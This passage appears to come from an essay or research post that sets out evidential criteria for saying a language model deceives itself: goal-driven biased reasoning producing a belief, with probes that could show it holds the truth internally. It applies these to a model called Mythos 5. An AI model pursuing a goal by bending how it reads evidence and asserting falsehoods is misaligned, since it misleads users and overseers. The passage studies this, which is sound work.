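2. Other instances with the same evidence, including the same instructions, but without the same goal mostly reach the opposite conclusion.
3. The model has a goal that it pursues flexibly, and changing the goal while keeping the evidence the same changes how it reads the evidence.
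4. Removing the biased reasoning removes the belief.
5. The goal, the bias and the belief all occur in one instance.

Someone who thinks self-deception involves believing both the truth and the falsehood would need a sixth finding, that the same instance also represents the truth and acts on it under some other access condition. A probe that contradicted the model's answer would support this finding, provided that changing the internal state it reads also changed the model's behavior. The evidence on Mythos 5 comes close to establishing the second finding, but the model's behavior casts doubt on the first, and Anthropic's tests do not establish the third.
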